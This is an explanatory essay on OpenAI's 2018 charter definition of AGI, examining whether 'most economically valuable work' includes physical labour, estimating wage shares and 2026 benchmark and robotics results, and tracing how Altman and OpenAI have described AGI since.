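# OpenAI's charter definition of AGI and whether it includes physical work

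## What the 2018 charter says about AGI

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Researchers use the term AGI loosely, for AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI gave its own definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI did not explain the definition further in the charter, so it is unclear whether "work" includes physical work, meaning paid work that requires acting on objects or people, such as building, cleaning, nursing or driving, or only cognitive work, which a person can do entirely through a computer.

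The charter is a public statement of principles, a few hundred words long. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, gave the full text to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on April 18, 2018 (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). He said the document "governs how we as an organization approach our mission and the broader community", and offered it as an example, hoping that other private companies would publicly commit to similar standards. On the charter's web page, OpenAI says the text reflects two years of work on strategy, with comments from people inside and outside the organization.

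The charter defines AGI in its opening mission statement. Four groups of commitments follow, on sharing AGI's benefits widely, long-term safety, staying at the front of AI research, and cooperating with other institutions. Nearly all of them use the word AGI, so their meaning depends on how a reader interprets the definition.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" seems to exclude a tool that waits for an instruction at every step. But OpenAI didn't specify how long a task a system must finish alone, or how much human supervision would disqualify it. A programming agent might work unaided for a day and then need an engineer to approve the result. Most human employees also have someone who checks their work, so a final review can hardly count against the agent. It is less clear whether the agent would qualify if an engineer had to step in every hour.

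*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that scores definitions of AGI against common criteria, gives the charter partial credit on autonomy, on the ground that its definition implies a position without stating one. That is a little harsh, since the definition includes the word "autonomous", though it does not specify how autonomous a system must be. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) treats autonomy as separate from generality (breadth of ability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and points out that a system can be general yet need constant oversight, or autonomous yet narrow. The charter names only autonomy, and covers the other two indirectly through the range of work a system can do and how well it does it.

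*AGI*, an overview by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, quotes the charter but defines AGI differently, as AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on "complex, months-long projects". This definition specifies the length of the task, the standard of performance and the kind of work, all of which OpenAI left open.

OpenAI used the plural "systems" and did not require any single system to be general. If several hundred models each did a different job better than the people who now do it, such as drafting contracts, reading medical scans or keeping accounts, together they would outperform humans at a great deal of paid work, although none would be a general intelligence in the ordinary sense. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* allows for this case in its summary of economic definitions, which covers "a system,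 or collection of systems".

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints an older definition that shows why the difference matters. The definition's author took human-level AI to imply that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay, but argued for pursuing that goal with general-purpose systems that can learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than with special-purpose ones. Special-purpose systems could therefore have this effect on work without any general-purpose machine, and OpenAI's definition is based on the effect. The word "systems" also covers a model together with a robot that it controls.

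"Outperform humans" is vaguer still, because OpenAI didn't specify which humans or how to compare performance. A program might give better tax advice than the average adult, worse advice than the average accountant, and much worse advice than the best tax lawyer. Accountants seem the natural comparison, since their work is at stake, but readers have to infer that. A 2023 Google DeepMind paper, which METR summarizes, addresses this problem by defining five levels. A system at the lowest level, "Emerging", matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks, and one at the highest, "Superhuman", outperforms every skilled person.

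The charter requires AGI to outperform humans, not just equal them. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares this definition with two others. Microsoft describes AGI as the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks, and Google describes it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Read literally, OpenAI's test is stricter than Google's in one respect, because equal performance does not meet it. Later writers tend to soften this requirement. Both *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, group the charter with definitions that require performance "at or above" human level.

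*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also describes economic definitions as requiring that AI do the work "more cheaply". The charter contains no such condition and doesn't mention speed either, though a definition about economic value would naturally count both. If an AI system writes a slightly better market report than a human analyst at ten times the analyst's cost, it wins on quality, but no sensible employer would switch to it. A translation that is slightly worse than a professional's but arrives in a second may be worth more to most buyers.

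Even with the terms settled, someone would have to compare AI with humans, and Clark told the subcommittee that in 2018 the field lacked basic inputs for measuring AI progress. Robotics researchers had no standardized environments for testing robots, makers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret, and there was little coordinated evaluation of whether AI was ready for areas such as healthcare.

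*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" ambiguous about both which tasks qualify and what "most" means. If AI outperformed people in jobs that account for 60 percent of all pay but only 40 percent of all workers, it would meet the definition measured by wages but not by number of workers. Similarly, a system that can keep a builder's accounts but can't lay bricks could be judged to do the relevant part of the job or to lack most of it, depending on which tasks count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also criticizes the charter for this ambiguity. OpenAI evidently meant the phrase to be broad, but the charter gives no rule for which occupations to include, so whoever applies the definition has to choose them.

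### A test of work rather than of mind

Most other definitions of AGI start from mental ability. An early one appears in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about how new technologies might set off arms races. METR quotes this definition next to OpenAI's. It describes systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, that can learn general knowledge and reason with it, and that people can use "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

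The first two parts of Gubrud's definition concern what goes on inside the machine, and OpenAI's definition has no counterpart to them. The third part is closer to the charter because it concerns usefulness on the job. Gubrud's examples are organizing and running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analyzing intelligence data and planning a battle. He added that the systems need not be conscious or have any competence that their application does not require. But he imagined machines replacing the human brain in those operations. A mine also needs people or equipment to dig, and his definition does not require the AI system to do that. OpenAI's definition is based on the work itself and does not mention a brain, which is why the question of physical work arises so sharply for the charter.

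Recent definitions based on mental ability are often more exact. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes one that requires AI to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Another uses ideas from psychology to divide general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts established tests of human ability to each. It gives OpenAI's GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. To compute such a score from the charter definition, someone would first have to decide which jobs to include and how to weight them. OpenAI has sometimes defined AGI by mental ability too. An older OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, gives the same mission but explains AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

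There is still a good case for the economic test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that AGI, whatever it turns out to be, matters because of its effect on work, so a definition tied to work measures what society cares about. An employer or a finance ministry has little use for a score on a memory test. The paper also gives the standard objection that economic value is not a cognitive property. The value of a task depends on wages, prices, laws and tastes. If the pay for translation collapses, translation makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work, and an AI system that excels at it moves further from the charter's threshold even though the system hasn't changed.

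*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) raises a different objection, that measuring intelligence by economically valuable work assumes other kinds of work are less valuable, a value judgment that no technical finding can supply. For example, caring for an elderly parent counts as economic activity only when a paid carer does it. The paper does credit OpenAI's definition with being perhaps the most explicit about its values of those it examines. The objection is fair if the charter is read as an account of intelligence, but weaker if OpenAI only wanted a marker for when AI would transform the economy. The charter's text fits either purpose.

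### What depends on the word

The definition matters because OpenAI uses the term AGI to state its mission in the charter. OpenAI says it will try to build safe and beneficial AGI directly, but will "also consider our mission fulfilled" if its work helps others to do so. Whether it has fulfilled its mission therefore depends on what counts as AGI, whoever builds it.

In the charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stages of building AGI could turn into "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". So if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

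Success here means building AGI, so the gaps in the definition also affect this commitment. For example, a safety-conscious rival might be likely to have software that outperforms people at most computer-based jobs within eighteen months, while capable robots remain ten years away. If only cognitive work counts, the example trigger is met and OpenAI should be offering its help. If physical work also counts and makes up enough of the total, the rival is far from AGI and OpenAI can keep competing without breaking its commitment. The charter also doesn't specify who estimates the odds or judges whether a rival is safety-conscious enough. It presents its typical condition only as one that "might" apply, which leaves OpenAI a great deal of discretion.

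Regulators have since attached legal consequences to the mission. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by its nonprofit. In return for not objecting, Delaware's attorney general obtained several commitments, including that the new company will use the charter's principles to carry out the mission (Delaware News, 2025). A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025) also requires the company's board to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has followed the restructuring, calls this the most important of 20 concessions. The mission centers on AGI, and OpenAI (2025) repeated the charter's definition of the term word for word in a May 2025 letter making its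 case to California's attorney general.

### The charter in 2026

The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) found that the text had not changed since at least March 2019. The definition and all four groups of commitments in the August 2026 copy also match those in Clark's testimony, which dates from the month the charter was published. By contrast, Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement in nine years of OpenAI's tax filings.

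OpenAI now has a second statement of principles alongside the charter. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26 by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It repeats the mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but does not define AGI. The abbreviation appears only once more, where Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with "governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further with its own work.

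Altman mentioned neither the charter nor the commitment to stop competing and assist. Collaborating on a safety problem is a much smaller commitment, since OpenAI could do it while still competing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, a news report for Euronews, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, which is more than the evidence supports. Altman did not withdraw the commitment, he promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's operating principles change, and the charter page still had the old wording four months later. The Delaware condition also refers to the charter by name.

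OpenAI appears to have stopped drawing attention to the promise. In its public policy agenda of June 3, OpenAI (2026) said that "five core principles", Altman's five, guide its work, and left out the charter. The charter's page still introduced the charter as the source of the principles OpenAI uses to carry out its mission. The company's tone on competition has also changed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards for the industry. They also praised commercial competition, saying it speeds progress, offers people alternatives and "helps prevent a concentration of power".

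## Does "economically valuable work" include physical work?

The all-work reading takes the charter definition literally and counts any work that people pay for, including bricklaying and nursing. The cognitive-only reading leaves out physical work, and it better fits most of what Altman and OpenAI have said and measured since 2022. The choice matters because AI software has advanced much faster than robots have.

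### The case for counting all work

OpenAI wrote "most economically valuable work" without any exception. A plumber's work is economically valuable in the ordinary sense of the words, and OpenAI could have excluded it by adding "cognitive" before "work", as Google does in its definition. The word "most" also makes an unstated exception less likely. It already allows for some jobs that AI can't do, so OpenAI had no need to exempt physical jobs.

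OpenAI had also been working on robots for years. In June 2016, it published a list of technical goals under the names of Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Altman and Elon Musk (OpenAI, 2016). One goal was to get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework. Others included building an agent that understands language and an agent that can play many different games. The founders expected learning algorithms to become reliable enough for a general-purpose robot, but they also valued the robot partly as a research tool, calling robotics "a good testbed for many challenges in AI".

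In October 2017, six months before the charter, OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation* described robot controllers trained entirely in simulation. The researchers randomly varied friction, delays and sensor noise so that the controllers would also work on real robots. They took the results as further evidence that this method could produce general-purpose robots. In 2019, OpenAI used a version of the method to teach a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube.

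OpenAI then closed its robotics team in 2021. The Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) accepts that the charter's wording might imply robotics, but takes the closure as a sign that OpenAI didn't intend to include it. This is weak evidence, because the closure came three years after the charter, and a company can drop part of a goal for the time being because it is too hard. Altman's own explanation was similar. In March 2024, he said that OpenAI was small and had to focus, that robots had been "hard for the wrong reason", and that the company would return to them (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). Two months later, Forbes reported that OpenAI was rebuilding a robotics team. This doesn't prove that the charter's definition includes physical work either, since a company can build robots without regarding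 them as part of AGI.

Altman came closest to the all-work reading in Scale AI's *The Future of AI Research with Sam Altman of Open AI* (2021). The interviewer, Alexandr Wang, asked for his personal test of a system that could learn to do anything humans can do. Altman answered that such a system would be so valuable that its effect would show up in the economy, and that doing "some significant percentage of human labor really well" would pass his test. He didn't limit this to work at a computer. But he was speaking off the cuff, and a "significant percentage" could be much less than "most".

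### The case for counting only cognitive work

A year later, Altman described AGI more narrowly. He compared it to a median human you could hire as a coworker, and said it could do anything "you'd be happy with a remote coworker doing just behind a computer". His examples were learning to be a doctor and a very competent programmer. A doctor behind a computer can read a scan or advise a patient but can't perform surgery, so this version of AGI would do only part of a doctor's job.

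IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* places this remark in a 2022 interview on Lex Fridman's podcast, but Altman first appeared there in March 2023. The remark almost certainly comes from an interview with Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock. Greylock's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2022) dates the recording to September 13, 2022, and the video on Greylock's channel has a chapter called "Define AGI". Altman also repeated the comparison. *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*, a 2023 profile in New York magazine, quotes him calling AGI "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker".

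On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, Altman treated robots as separate from AGI. He said it would be depressing to have AGI and still need a human for anything in the physical world, and hoped that "we also get humanoid robots" as part of the same transition. The worry makes sense only if AGI can exist without robots. But Altman wasn't interpreting the charter, and he said a moment later that people use "extremely different definitions" of AGI. He also discussed software and robots separately in 2025. PC Gamer's *In a mere decade everyone on earth will be capable of accomplishing* quotes him imagining virtual coworkers in "every field of knowledge work", while TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp* reports his view that robots able to build other robots "aren't that far off".

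OpenAI's main test of AI on paid work also leaves out most physical work. GDPval, introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. OpenAI chose the occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, but only from those it classed as mainly digital, meaning that at least 60 percent of their tasks involved no physical or manual work. Experts from each occupation then compared AI output with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. Nurses are included, but the test covers their documents and plans, not their bedside work. OpenAI may have chosen to measure digital work first because it is much easier to send to graders than physical work.

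A more substantial reason to focus on cognitive work is that automating it may lead to the automation of physical work. METR, whose definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, lists robots that can do virtually all physical tasks among the possible results of AGI, especially if AI automates research on AI and robotics. If AGI would lead to such robots, the cognitive threshold is the one that governments and rival companies need to watch. But even excellent robot designs would need factories, parts and testing in real buildings, and nobody knows how long that would take.

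The charter's wording better supports the reading that includes all work, physical and cognitive. But OpenAI's leaders are more likely to count only cognitive work when deciding what to call AGI, since Altman has repeatedly said that AGI could arrive before capable robots.

### Google DeepMind's objection

Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should not require physical ability, although such ability makes a system more general. They note that most definitions focus on cognitive tasks and that physical abilities seem to lag behind cognitive ones. They also acknowledge that a system might need a body to learn some of what it must know about the world, in which case robots would matter as a route to AGI.

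Excluding physical ability is reasonable for a definition of intelligence, since a person who becomes paralyzed doesn't become less intelligent. It is less convincing for a definition based on work, because a paralyzed bricklayer can no longer do the work customers pay for. Robots lag behind software, but that is also a poor reason to exclude physical work from the charter definition. It may only mean that AGI, in the charter's sense, is further away.

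They also like the charter definition's focus on what AI can do and its use of economic value as a possible measure, but they have two criticisms. First, some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. They concede that the market captures part of this, since people pay for novels and good managers. Second, economic value seems to require deployment, and an AI system might be able to do a valuable job but never do it because of the law or public opposition.

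The deployment problem is avoidable because OpenAI's wording requires AI to outperform humans, and a controlled trial can establish that before any employer uses the system. GDPval works this way. Even if a court refuses to let an AI system argue a case, experienced lawyers can compare its brief with a human's.

Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition at the "Exceptional" level of their scale, where a system performs at least as well as the top 1 percent of skilled adults. This is a demanding reading of "outperform humans", since a system could outperform nearly every working accountant without reaching that level. Their scale for general systems also covers only non-physical tasks, so placing OpenAI's definition on it assumes that the definition covers only cognitive work.

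### How much work is "most"?

"Most" naturally means more than half, but the result depends on whether work is measured in jobs, hours or wages. Counting hours gives less weight to part-time jobs than counting jobs does. Wages seem the closest measure of economic value, although they also reflect bargaining power and licensing rules.

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) gives a widely used estimate that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. Dingel and Neiman used surveys of what each occupation involves, and ruled out occupations where, for example, most workers were outdoors every day or handling objects was very important. Their figures only approximate the share of work that is cognitive, since they count most teaching as possible from home, including the teaching of young children.

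Suppose AI outperforms humans at all of this cognitive work but at no physical work. Measured by wages, that is 46 percent of all work, so AI doesn't meet the all-work reading, which requires more than 50 percent. To meet it, AI would also need to outperform humans at about 7.4 percent of physical work (just over 4 of its 54 percentage points). The cognitive-only reading requires AI to outperform humans at just over half of cognitive work, or just over 23 percent of all work measured by wages.

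| Measure | Cognitive share | Physical work also needed on the all-work reading | Threshold on the cognitive-only reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 46% | more than 7.4% of physical wages | more than 23% of all wages |
| Jobs | 37% | more than 20.6% of physical jobs | more than 18.5% of all jobs |

The all-work reading therefore doesn't require robots that can do everything. If software could do all cognitive work, robots that outperformed people in a few large occupations might be enough, at least measured by wages. The two readings differ most while AI is still improving at cognitive work. An AI system that outperforms humans only at cognitive work worth 30 percent of all wages would be AGI on the cognitive-only reading but well short of it on the all-work reading.

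Counting tasks instead of whole jobs could change the result. Dingel and Neiman's method classes a nurse's whole job as physical, but nurses also write notes and plan care. It classes a lawyer's job as remote, though some lawyers have to appear in court. Suppose, purely for illustration, that cognitive tasks make up 90 percent of the work in remote jobs and 25 percent of the work in other jobs. Weighted by wages, cognitive tasks would then make up 41.4 plus 13.5 percent of all work, or about 55 percent, and software alone could meet the all-work reading. If the figures were 80 and 15 percent instead, the total would be about 45 percent, and software alone could not meet it.

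Tasks are also harder to weigh than jobs. A hospital pays a nurse one salary, so writing notes and giving injections have no separate market prices. Dividing the salary by the time spent on each task is simple, but it undervalues a brief task on which a patient's life depends. Tasks within a job also depend on each other. An AI system that writes perfect notes still needs someone to examine the patient, so outperforming nurses at half their tasks isn't the same as replacing half the nurses.

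### Whether to hold the economy fixed

All of these sums assume that the mix of work stays the same, but automation changes it. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and only a small fraction do now. Farm machinery outperforms humans at most economically valuable work if judged by the old mix of jobs, but that would be an absurd description of today's economy because people have moved into other work.

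One response is to measure after the economy adjusts, so that AI counts as AGI only if it can still do more than half of all valuable work once people have moved into new jobs and prices have changed. This rules out the tractor, but it can make AI seem less important as it gets cheaper. Suppose an economy spends $46 on cognitive work for every $54 on physical work. If AI cuts the price of cognitive work by 90 percent and buyers double the amount they use, spending on it falls to $9.20, or about 15 percent of the total. On the all-work reading, AI would then be further from the threshold, even though people are getting twice as much cognitive work.

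Someone in 1800 who asked what share of today's economy is farm machinery would make a similar mistake. The share would be tiny, and it would not reflect how much the machinery had changed people's lives.

Holding the economy fixed avoids that error but makes the test too easy over a long period. Ordinary software would pass if it took over half of today's tasks during the next fifty years, although most people would experience this as normal economic growth. A sensible compromise is to use the mix of paid work from a few years before the test. AI that quickly overtook people at most of their current work would then pass, but farm machinery introduced over two centuries would not. AI that took over work slowly might never pass, because the mix would keep shifting, but that seems acceptable for a definition meant to mark a dramatic change.

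### Where AI stood in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a good test of the cognitive-only reading because it uses complete projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. AI agents receive the same brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find the result at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

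That is still below half, even though the index counts work that only equals a human's. If the score held for all cognitive work, the best agent would match or beat professionals at about 19 percent of work by wages, compared with the 23 percent that the cognitive-only reading requires. The comparison is rough because freelance design projects aren't representative of office work and leave out long collaboration with colleagues. But scores are rising so fast that the next model or two could pass half.

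The figure is much higher on GDPval, where OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten professionals in about 71 percent of comparisons. GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and are usually shorter than the freelance projects, which may explain much of the difference. An advocate of the cognitive-only reading could therefore have argued a year ago that AI had passed the threshold, by choosing the easier test and counting ties as wins.

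Robots are much further behind. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February report for the research organization Epoch AI, assessed the best available robot for each of a range of tasks. Robots already deliver food in several cities and carry goods around warehouses. They can also pick up and move varied items in warehouses with more than 99 percent reliability. Amazon's Vulcan arm does this at close to human speed, and it handles more items in a day than a person because it takes no breaks. But Vulcan is fixed in place and works in an area without people.

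Performance drops sharply in less controlled settings. A humanoid robot from the company Figure sorted packages for an hour with about 95 percent accuracy, but was roughly four times slower than an average worker. On a set of difficult household tasks, robots from Physical Intelligence succeeded about 52 percent of the time. No robot could assemble a piece of IKEA furniture. In the closest attempt, a robot positioned planks of a single type while a human put in the screws. Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller problem than transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without extensive retraining. A warehouse can arrange its shelves to suit a robot, but a nurse or builder constantly meets new situations. The exceptions were folding laundry and tidying, which robots had managed in unfamiliar homes.

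Most industrial robots presumably wouldn't meet the charter's "highly autonomous" condition. A typical welding arm repeats a scripted movement on the same part of a car thousands of times. Rivière and Denain exclude such machines because they don't perceive their surroundings or make decisions.

No one has converted these robot results into a share of wages. If we generously assume that robots outperform people at a tenth of physical work, that would add 5.4 percent of all wages to the 19 percent from the Remote Labor Index. The total would be about 24 percent, roughly half of what the all-work reading requires.

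## How Altman and OpenAI have described AGI since 2018

By these estimates, AI in late 2026 fell short of the charter definition on either reading. Yet in September, Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Other descriptions of AGI that OpenAI and its leaders have given since 2018 help explain the remark. Some set a much higher bar than the charter, some a lower one, and most aren't about paid work.

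### From work to intelligence

When OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, Brockman wrote that an AGI would be a system that could master a field of study as well as a world expert, and master "more fields than any one human". He compared it to a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach.

Brockman's description sets a higher bar than the charter's, since most paid work doesn't require a world expert. It also requires a single system, while the charter allows several. But he was describing fields of study rather than jobs. A system could match Curie's understanding of chemistry without being able to handle lab equipment. Good accounting and translation software could also take over a lot of paid work without being able to compose like Bach. In the same announcement, Brockman called the technology that OpenAI planned to license to Microsoft "pre-AGI",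 so OpenAI was already using the term to mark a commercial boundary.

Over the next three years, Altman described AGI more modestly, first as a system that does a significant share of human labor, then as the equivalent of a median remote coworker. In February 2023, OpenAI shifted its description again, from work to intelligence. Its essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and a world where everyone has help with "almost any cognitive task". It is unclear whether this standard is higher or lower than the earlier ones, because "generally smarter than humans" could mean smarter than the average person or smarter than everyone, and a very clever system might still be too unreliable to do a job.

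OpenAI also wrote in the essay that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". Altman went further in 2024, telling an interviewer that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time" and that they would probably not agree even on the year it arrived. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* contrasts this open-ended view with the charter. The open-ended view also makes the charter harder to apply, because OpenAI's promise to assist a rival might take effect when AGI is probably less than two years away, and that is difficult to judge if informed people can't agree on the year even afterwards.

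Definitions of AGI outside OpenAI also moved away from physical work. In 1970, computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could grease a car, and a later test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the internet, which is the kind of work Altman's remote coworker would do.

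### The five levels

In July 2024, OpenAI showed its employees a scale of AI progress at a company meeting, and Bloomberg reported it the same week. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the levels from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced:

1. **Chatbots** can hold a conversation.
2. **Reasoners** can solve problems at a human level. OpenAI's executives compared them to a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
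3. **Agents** can take actions, for example booking a trip instead of only suggesting one.
4. **Innovators** can help people invent things.
5. **Organizations** can do the work of an entire organization.

OpenAI's leaders told staff that its models were at level 1 but close to level 2. The Decoder reported that they also showed a model based on GPT-4 with some new abilities that approached human reasoning.

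No level of OpenAI's scale mentions physical work, so the scale, like the charter, leaves open whether such work counts. Level 5 might include it, since the work of a construction company includes construction, but a system that could do everything an insurance company does would presumably also qualify. Google DeepMind's scale, by contrast, specifies non-physical tasks.

The term AGI doesn't appear in the list either. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at level 4, level 5 or a level not yet listed. The Decoder equated the charter definition with level 5, but the two only roughly match. An AI system might outperform people in most individual jobs and still run a company badly, because running a company also requires coordinating those jobs.

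Altman left the question open in a Bloomberg interview published in January 2025, saying that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He hoped the levels would give "more specific grounding" on progress than asking whether a system is AGI. That is a sensible aim, since a yes-or-no answer hides the large difference between a chatbot and an agent that can work unaided for a day. But the levels are only more specific if people can tell when a system has reached one, and Axios pointed out that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI.

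There is also a good case that the levels are different uses of AI and not an ordered scale. Many grocery stores and taxi companies have no employee with a doctorate, so AI might do an organization's work without fitting the description of a reasoner. It might also help with inventions without being able to act alone. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was helping biologists years ago, although it can't hold a conversation. If AI can reach the levels in any order, we can't tell how far a system is from level 5 just because it is at level 3.

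OpenAI's own products, though, have followed the order of the levels fairly well. The company released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and an agent that could operate a web browser the following January. By September 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its newest model had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The levels seem to have worked better as a plan for OpenAI's general-purpose models than as a measure of AI in general.

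### Playing the term down

In December 2024, Altman predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less". Heath's article *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise that AGI could "elevate humanity". The headline is a fair inference, since AI that outperformed humans at most economically valuable work should matter enormously, and Altman therefore probably had in mind a weaker system than the charter describes. But he may also have expected employers to adopt even very capable AI slowly.

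Altman made three different statements about AGI in January 2025. He wrote in a personal blog post that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Al-Sibai, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*). In the Bloomberg interview, he called AGI "a very sloppy term". On January 20, after rumors that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, he posted that the company had not built it and would not deploy it the next month (Fortune, 2025). These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can know how to build something it hasn't built. But "as we have traditionally understood it" implies that AGI has a settled meaning, which is at odds with calling the term sloppy.

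PYMNTS repeated the confusion when it headlined its account of the interview with the claim that OpenAI's new model had passed the "AGI threshold". The model had scored 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles with a passing score of 85 percent. Altman had described the test only as a "North Star toward AGI".

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" but said that OpenAI generally meant a system that could tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. This definition is easier to satisfy than the charter's, because "human level" doesn't require AI to outperform anyone and "many fields" can cover far less than most work. In a footnote, Altman added that he didn't intend to alter or interpret the definitions in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, which affected the two companies' rights.

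In August, when asked on CNBC about AGI and OpenAI's new GPT-5 model, he said "it's not a super useful term", according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2025) republished. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) contrasts this with his confidence in January.

Altman was shifting his attention to discovery and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI* reports on an interview with The Rundown AI in which he called AGI a fuzzy concept for which he had multiple definitions. He was more interested in AI's first steps toward discovering new knowledge. This put more emphasis on an existing idea, since OpenAI had suggested in 2023 that AI able to accelerate science might matter more than everything else.

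In a December 2025 interview for the Big Technology podcast (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*), Altman proposed moving on from AGI. He suggested agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far, and added, "okay, fine, we built AGIs", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He said the confusion arose because "we never defined that".

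That is wrong, since the charter contains a definition. Altman might have meant that OpenAI never defined AGI precisely enough to test, which is true. He was more exact about superintelligence, which he said might be defined as a system that does a better job as US president, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person can, even with AI's help. Unlike the charter's definition of AGI, this one specifies the jobs, all of which are cognitive work, and the people the system must outperform.

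Altman evidently doesn't regard level 5, AI that can do the work of an organization, as the threshold for AGI either. In the Rundown interview, he expected it to be years before AI agents could run a billion-dollar company by themselves. That is harder than running a small organization, but if he thought AGI had to do an organization's work, he could hardly say that we have already passed it.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

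In early 2026, about two months after proposing that everyone agree AGI had already come and gone, Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it" (Richard Nieva, *The Alchemist of AI*, 2026). A few days later, he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI still required "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". The Verge highlighted the exchange in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

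In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the term in yet another way. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) listed three goals: building an automated AI researcher, accelerating the economy and giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". It also described a transition to "the post-AGI world", but did not define AGI. A personal AGI sounds like an assistant that millions of people can own, while a post-AGI world implies a single historic change, though the same technology could fit both descriptions. The plan puts less weight on autonomy than the charter does. Altman and Pachocki rejected "entirely automating everything" and wanted people to keep setting the direction of the work.

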